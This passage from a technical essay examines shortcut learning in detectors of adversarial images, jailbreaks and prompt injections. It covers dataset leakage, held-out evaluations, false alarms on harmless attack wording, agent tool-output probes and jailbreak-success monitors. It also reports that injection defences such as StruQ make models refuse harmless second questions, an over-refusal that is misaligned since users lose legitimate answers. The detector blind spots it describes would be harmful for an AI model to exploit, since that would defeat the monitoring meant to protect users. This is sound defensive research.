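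The five recommendations are mainly about security, and none includes using failed attacks or harmlessly altered images as negatives. Testing on CIFAR-10 would expose a detector that relies on MNIST's border, but a detector that flagged every altered photograph could still satisfy all five, so the trivial rule, the intervention and the separate scores are also needed.

### A worked report card

In this example, which uses invented numbers, designers train a neural network to detect FGSM attacks with ε = 0.1 on MNIST. They test it on 1,000 clean digits and an attacked copy of each. They discard the 300 attacks that failed, keep the 700 that succeeded and report an AUROC of 0.99. At the threshold they choose, the detector flags 679 of the successful attacks (97%) and 10 of the clean digits (1%).

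| Test | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial rule | Average border brightness has an AUROC of 1.00 on the same images | Fail |
| Border reset to black | 540 of the 679 flagged successes still fool the classifier; the detector now flags 59 of them (11%) | Fail |
| Border change added to clean digits | The classifier is right on 980 digits; the detector flags 921 of them (94%) | Fail |
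| Successes against failures | It flags 97% of successes and 95% of failures, for an AUROC of 0.51 as a yes/no rule | Fail |
| Grouped split and shuffled labels | AUROC stays at 0.99 with related images together, and is 0.50 with shuffled labels | Pass |
| Harmless change | It flags 1.5% of slightly rotated clean digits | Pass, but rotation leaves the border black |
| Saliency map | 58% of the map's total is on the 65 always-black pixels | Suggests reliance on the border |
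| Informed attacker | Not run | Unknown |

The designers can claim that the network separates successful FGSM attacks with ε = 0.1 from untouched MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.99, and that leakage between training and test data doesn't seem to explain the score. They can also offer it as a tamper alarm for systems that receive only digits on a black background. It catches 95% of failed attacks, which an operator looking for attempted attacks would want.

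The results don't show that the detector detects wrong answers, because it flags altered images almost as often when the classifier is right. Its score of 0.99 is not an advance either, since an average over a few pixels does better. The results also provide no basis for claims about photographs, other attacks or digits scanned from grey paper.

Restoring the border left 481 images that fooled the classifier without raising an alarm, or 71% of the successful attacks that the detector had caught before. This result would contradict a claim that the detector is secure, even without a test against an informed attacker.

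The network must also be using something besides the border, because after the reset it still flagged 11% of the images, compared with 1% of clean digits. That could be a weak sign of the classifier's mistake or just the roughness that FGSM leaves on the digit. Scoring successful and failed attacks separately, with the border reset in both, would help to distinguish the two.

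## The same shortcuts in detectors of malicious prompts

Detectors that screen prompts for language models can fail the same way as the border rule. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model produce something it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction, often hidden in an email or web page that the model reads, meant to make the model do something other than what its developer or user asked.

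### Datasets with only one label

Researchers usually train these detectors on several public datasets combined, many of which contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. Anything that identifies the source, such as format, length or topic, then predicts the label, as a bright border does on MNIST. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin then merged two closely related datasets, which left six with only malicious prompts, five with only harmless prompts and six with both.

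One of the harmless datasets contains emails from the company Enron. One of the malicious datasets contains attempts to extract a password, and every prompt in it begins with the same instructions telling the model to keep the password secret. A detector could learn to flag those instructions, which are part of the defence, and ignore the attack.

A rule that scored each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.97, given the dataset sizes and shares that Fomin reports. The source is also easy to identify, since a separate classifier that Fomin trained on features of a language model's activations named the correct dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

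### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin's detector is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. The main experiments used logistic regression on last-layer activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, taken at the end of the user's message.

Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests a detector on each part after training it on the other four. Every dataset contributes to every part, so a detector can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin instead trains on all the datasets except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

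| Language model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A separate test set from the same sources gave an AUROC of 0.997 on Llama, so it didn't reveal the problem either. The workshop abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* gives only the 8.4-point gap for Llama, and the full paper adds the other three models.

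The drop varied between datasets. On the password dataset, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, while on a mixed dataset called SafeGuard it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The drop also varied between language models. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of software tools, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

Part of the drop in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated the held-out figure, which pools the scores of 17 separately trained detectors. A score of 0.3 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. But ranking also got worse within single datasets, where the AUROC was as low as 0.655.

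Single-label datasets explain at most part of the gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contain many malicious and many harmless prompts. In these datasets, a prompt's source alone is a poor guide to its label, so the detector must also have learned patterns that hold within a dataset but not outside it.

Holding out one dataset can be too easy a test, because a similar one may remain in the training data. Two of the datasets consist of plainly harmful requests, and when Fomin held out both together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

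### Looking for dataset-specific features

To find out which parts of a detector depend on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as role-play. Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features, retrained it without each dataset in turn, and calculated each feature's retention:

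rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j when training includes every dataset, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when training leaves out dataset i. If a feature's weight drops from 2.0 to 0.3 without the dataset it depends on most, its retention is 0.15.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%.

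A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly signals that attack may lose its weight when the dataset is left out. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama lowered the average AUROC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensate when they are removed.

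When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted a prompt's source dataset, accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points on average. It rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, so the signs of a prompt's source seem to overlap with the signs of an attack. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Clearing the border of MNIST images poses a similar difficulty, because it can remove part of what fools the classifier. The best of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

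### Changing one thing in a harmless prompt

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for shortcuts more directly in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They aimed to vary the position, wording or topic of harmless prompts, one at a time. They studied detectors that are separate from the language model and two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, that retrain the model itself to resist injections.

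To test position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. These are the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a test of academic and general knowledge:

| Model and defence | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
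| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Attacks in the defences' training data often come late in the prompt, so the models seem to have learned to treat later text as suspect. This may be partly intentional. StruQ trains a model to prioritise the developer's instructions over any in the accompanying data, and an extra task at the end of a prompt resembles an injected one. Refusing the second question is still a mistake when the user asked both.

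The evidence for a topic shortcut is weaker. Li and colleagues tested the retrained models on science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, which are far from the subjects in the defences' training data, but they had no matched set of questions on familiar topics for comparison. Their abstract gives a loss of accuracy of up to 40%, but the average accuracies they report fell by 9 to 19 points.

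Nearly all of those averages also match the results for the two-question prompts, so they include the effect of position. StruQ lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 68% to 60% when an MMLU question came first, and from 62% to 5% when it came second. Most of the loss in this case therefore came from the question's position, not its topic.

### Harmless prompts with attack wording

Someone who asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code is using a word that is common in prompt injections. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a dataset called NotInject to find out whether detectors flag such requests:

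1. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks.
2. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no real connection with attacks, which left 113.
3. A language model wrote harmless prompts that used one, two or three of these words, 113 prompts for each number.
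4. The researchers checked all 339 prompts by hand.

The table shows how several detectors performed on attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject. The last column treats each detector as a yes/no rule, with attacks as positives and NotInject prompts as negatives.

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary prompts passed | NotInject prompts passed | AUROC, attacks against NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
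| PromptGuard | 97.10% | 26.82% | 0.88% | 0.49 |
| Fmops | 93.50% | 34.63% | 5.60% | 0.50 |
| Deepset | 91.50% | 34.06% | 5.31% | 0.48 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 48.60% | 86.20% | 56.64% | 0.53 |
| LakeraGuard | 53.19% | 90.89% | 87.61% | 0.70 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 28.28% | 95.18% | 99.71% | 0.64 |
| InjecGuard | 77.39% | 85.74% | 87.32% | 0.82 |

PromptGuard, Fmops and Deepset did no better than chance at distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts with similar wording. They also flagged about two-thirds or more of the ordinary prompts, so oversensitivity to attack wording can't be their only problem. LlamaGuard3 let through almost all of the harmless NotInject prompts, but also most of the attacks.

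Li and colleagues used the 113 NotInject prompts with three attack words, then removed those words and tested the detectors again. These are the shares of harmless prompts that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | NotInject, three attack words | Same NotInject prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
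| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Their abstract says that a single trigger word raises false alarms by up to 50%. The closest match in the results is the rise in LakeraGuard's false alarm rate from 9.1% to 58.5%, but that compares two different sets of prompts, and the NotInject prompts contain three trigger words each. Removing the trigger words from the same prompts is a fairer test. It lowered the false alarm rate by 30 percentage points for ProtectAIv2, but by only 11 for LakeraGuard and 1 for Deepset.

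The two studies also disagree about LakeraGuard. Li and Liu's figure implies that it flagged 42 of the 339 NotInject prompts. Even if all 42 were among the 113 prompts with three attack words, that would be only 37% of them, well below the other study's 58.5%. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, so it may have changed between the two studies, or the researchers may have used different settings.

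### Training on hard negatives

InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector, which they trained to ignore attack wording. They first trained a version on ordinary data and gave it every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any that the detector flagged pointed to a shortcut. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it passed rose from 64.31% to 87.32%, and the share of attacks it caught increased slightly, from 75.95% to 77.39%.

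That improvement may not carry over fully to prompts that people write. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training prompts and NotInject, using the same instructions, so the detector could have learned to pass prompts in that model's style.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar limit. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related subjects, 600 from curators who followed set guidelines and 872 from public sources. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but still flagged about a third of the prompts from public sources. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

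Adding hard negatives to the training data eliminated almost all false alarms on the curated prompts but left most of those on the public prompts. Adding more hard negatives of the same kind didn't close the gap. Shire and Kim didn't test hard negatives that resembled the public prompts, which might have worked better.

None of the trained detectors could, at any threshold, keep an F1 score of 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or less of the public prompts. The lowest rates at that F1 score were 22.6% for a fine-tuned neural network and 24.1% for a simple classifier based on word and phrase counts. The neural network's advantage was small and within the variation between training runs.

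### Matching the moment and the format

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act for a user through tools such as email or a calendar. An injection can reach an agent in the output of any tool. They note that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products to detect injections.

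Researchers usually test such probes on conversations that contain an attack. They label the moment just after the agent reads the injection as positive and the other moments as negative. Positives and negatives therefore differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether that text contains the injection.

A trivial rule can exploit these differences. Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. It used neither the text nor the language model's activations, yet its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications from its training data and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

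They then added two kinds of negatives to the training data. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added some attacks without special formatting as positives. The table compares the same type of classifier before and after, using medians over six language models:

| Share flagged | Seen applications, before | Seen applications, after | New applications, before | New applications, after |
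|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The new training data removed most of the probe's false alarms in familiar applications, with almost no drop in the number of attacks it caught. In new applications, however, the probe also missed many more attacks at the same threshold.

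Each kind of negative mainly removed its own shortcut. In seen applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe flagged 37% of twins. Even with both, it flagged 49% of harmless notices in two attack formats that the look-alikes in training hadn't covered, because it had partly learned to ignore specific formats rather than format in general.

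False alarms matter here because each one sends a tool output to a slower, more expensive check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many outputs would go to this second check in familiar applications if 1% of tool outputs carried an attack. At the default threshold, a probe trained the usual way would send about 315,000 of every million, compared with 74,000 for their probe.

### Successful and failed attacks on language models

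Most of these datasets label an attempt as malicious whether or not it worked. For example, Kale and Vishwanath trained their probes on every injection that an agent read, but the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs with the attack format used for testing.

Successful prompt injections can be very rare, whereas strong attacks on image classifiers seldom fail. In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge from Microsoft, people tried to make an email assistant carry out hidden instructions. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tracks how far each attempt got, for example whether it bypassed the defence or made the assistant call a tool. Only 0.814% of attempts in the first phase and 0.337% in the second succeeded completely.

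Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, built a monitor that looks specifically for jailbreaks that work:

1. It continues only if a moderation tool judges the language model's response to be harmful.
2. It separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. It replaces that request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm, and raises an alarm if the responses cover at least five kinds.

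The monitor's test set contained about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output and 81.5% of all attempts. The second rate is lower because the monitor, by design, doesn't flag attempts that get a harmless response. The two rates imply that about 85% of the attempts produced harmful output.

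The remaining 15% aren't all failed jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues explain that the moderation tool may have missed a harmful response, or that the request may have been too mild to produce one. A jailbreak that works can be counted as a failure because of what the attacker asked for.

Looking at the outcome helped the monitor catch unfamiliar attacks. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from two automated attack methods that weren't in the dataset. A second detector, which reads only the prompt and retrains itself every week, caught 10% and 14%. But the second detector did better on the dataset's own jailbreaks, catching 99.8% at the same 1% false-alarm rate. It can also block a prompt before the language model responds, which the monitor can't.

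### Predicting success from the prompt

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones, using the failures as negatives. Their dataset has 10,800 attempts covering 35 techniques and 300 harmful requests. An automated grader judged whether each of five language models had complied, and the researchers balanced successes and failures for training.

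The probes used each language model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On new prompts made with familiar techniques, they were right more than 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

A probe could get much of that accuracy by recognising the technique. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median technique succeeded in 4% of attempts and the best in 40%. Balancing successes and failures overall doesn't balance them within each technique, so knowing the technique would still help predict success. The random split between training and test data could also put the same harmful request in both, and some requests may succeed more often than others.

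Kirch and colleagues tested transfer by taking the ten most successful techniques and leaving one out of training each time. Average accuracy on the left-out technique was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. Accuracy was consistently higher for Mistral, which had no safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different techniques exploit different features of the prompt.

The probes learned something that affects whether a model complies. When the researchers shifted a model's activations in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with failed jailbreaks, the model refused more harmful requests. Shifting them the other way made it comply more often. This suggests that the probe recognised more than the jailbreak technique, but it doesn't show that all jailbreaks share a signature.

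### Where the comparison with images breaks down

A failed attack on a digit classifier leaves a readable digit that the classifier still labels correctly, so letting it through does no harm in itself. A failed jailbreak usually still makes a visibly harmful request, so labelling it negative would train a detector to pass text that a human moderator would flag. The jailbreak attempt is also visible in the wording, whereas an image detector can only look for traces of attack software.

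Injections are less clear-cut, because the same sentence can be legitimate or hostile depending on who wrote it. "Forward this to the accounts team" is an ordinary request from a user but could be an injection if it appears in a web page. Kale and Vishwanath therefore define an injection by whether it asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. A detector that receives only the tool output can't apply this definition, because it doesn't have the user's request.

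An attack's success depends on the target in both fields, but language models add further variation. In experiments by Kirch and colleagues, the median technique's success rate ranged from 2% on one Llama model to 26% on Mistral. Developers also retrain their models against known jailbreaks, so a prompt that works on one version can fail on the next. Even a single version may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on each try, it has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. A label of "failed" therefore means little unless the model, its version and the number of tries are also recorded.

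As with images, many operators want to know about failed attempts. Piet and colleagues allow their blocking detector to label unsuccessful attempts either way. If an operator wants attempts flagged, failed jailbreaks should be labelled as positives, and the useful hard negatives are harmless prompts that share an attack's wording, format or position. Failed jailbreaks are suitable negatives only for a detector meant to predict success. In that case, the researcher should compare successes and failures within the same technique and, where possible, the same harmful request.
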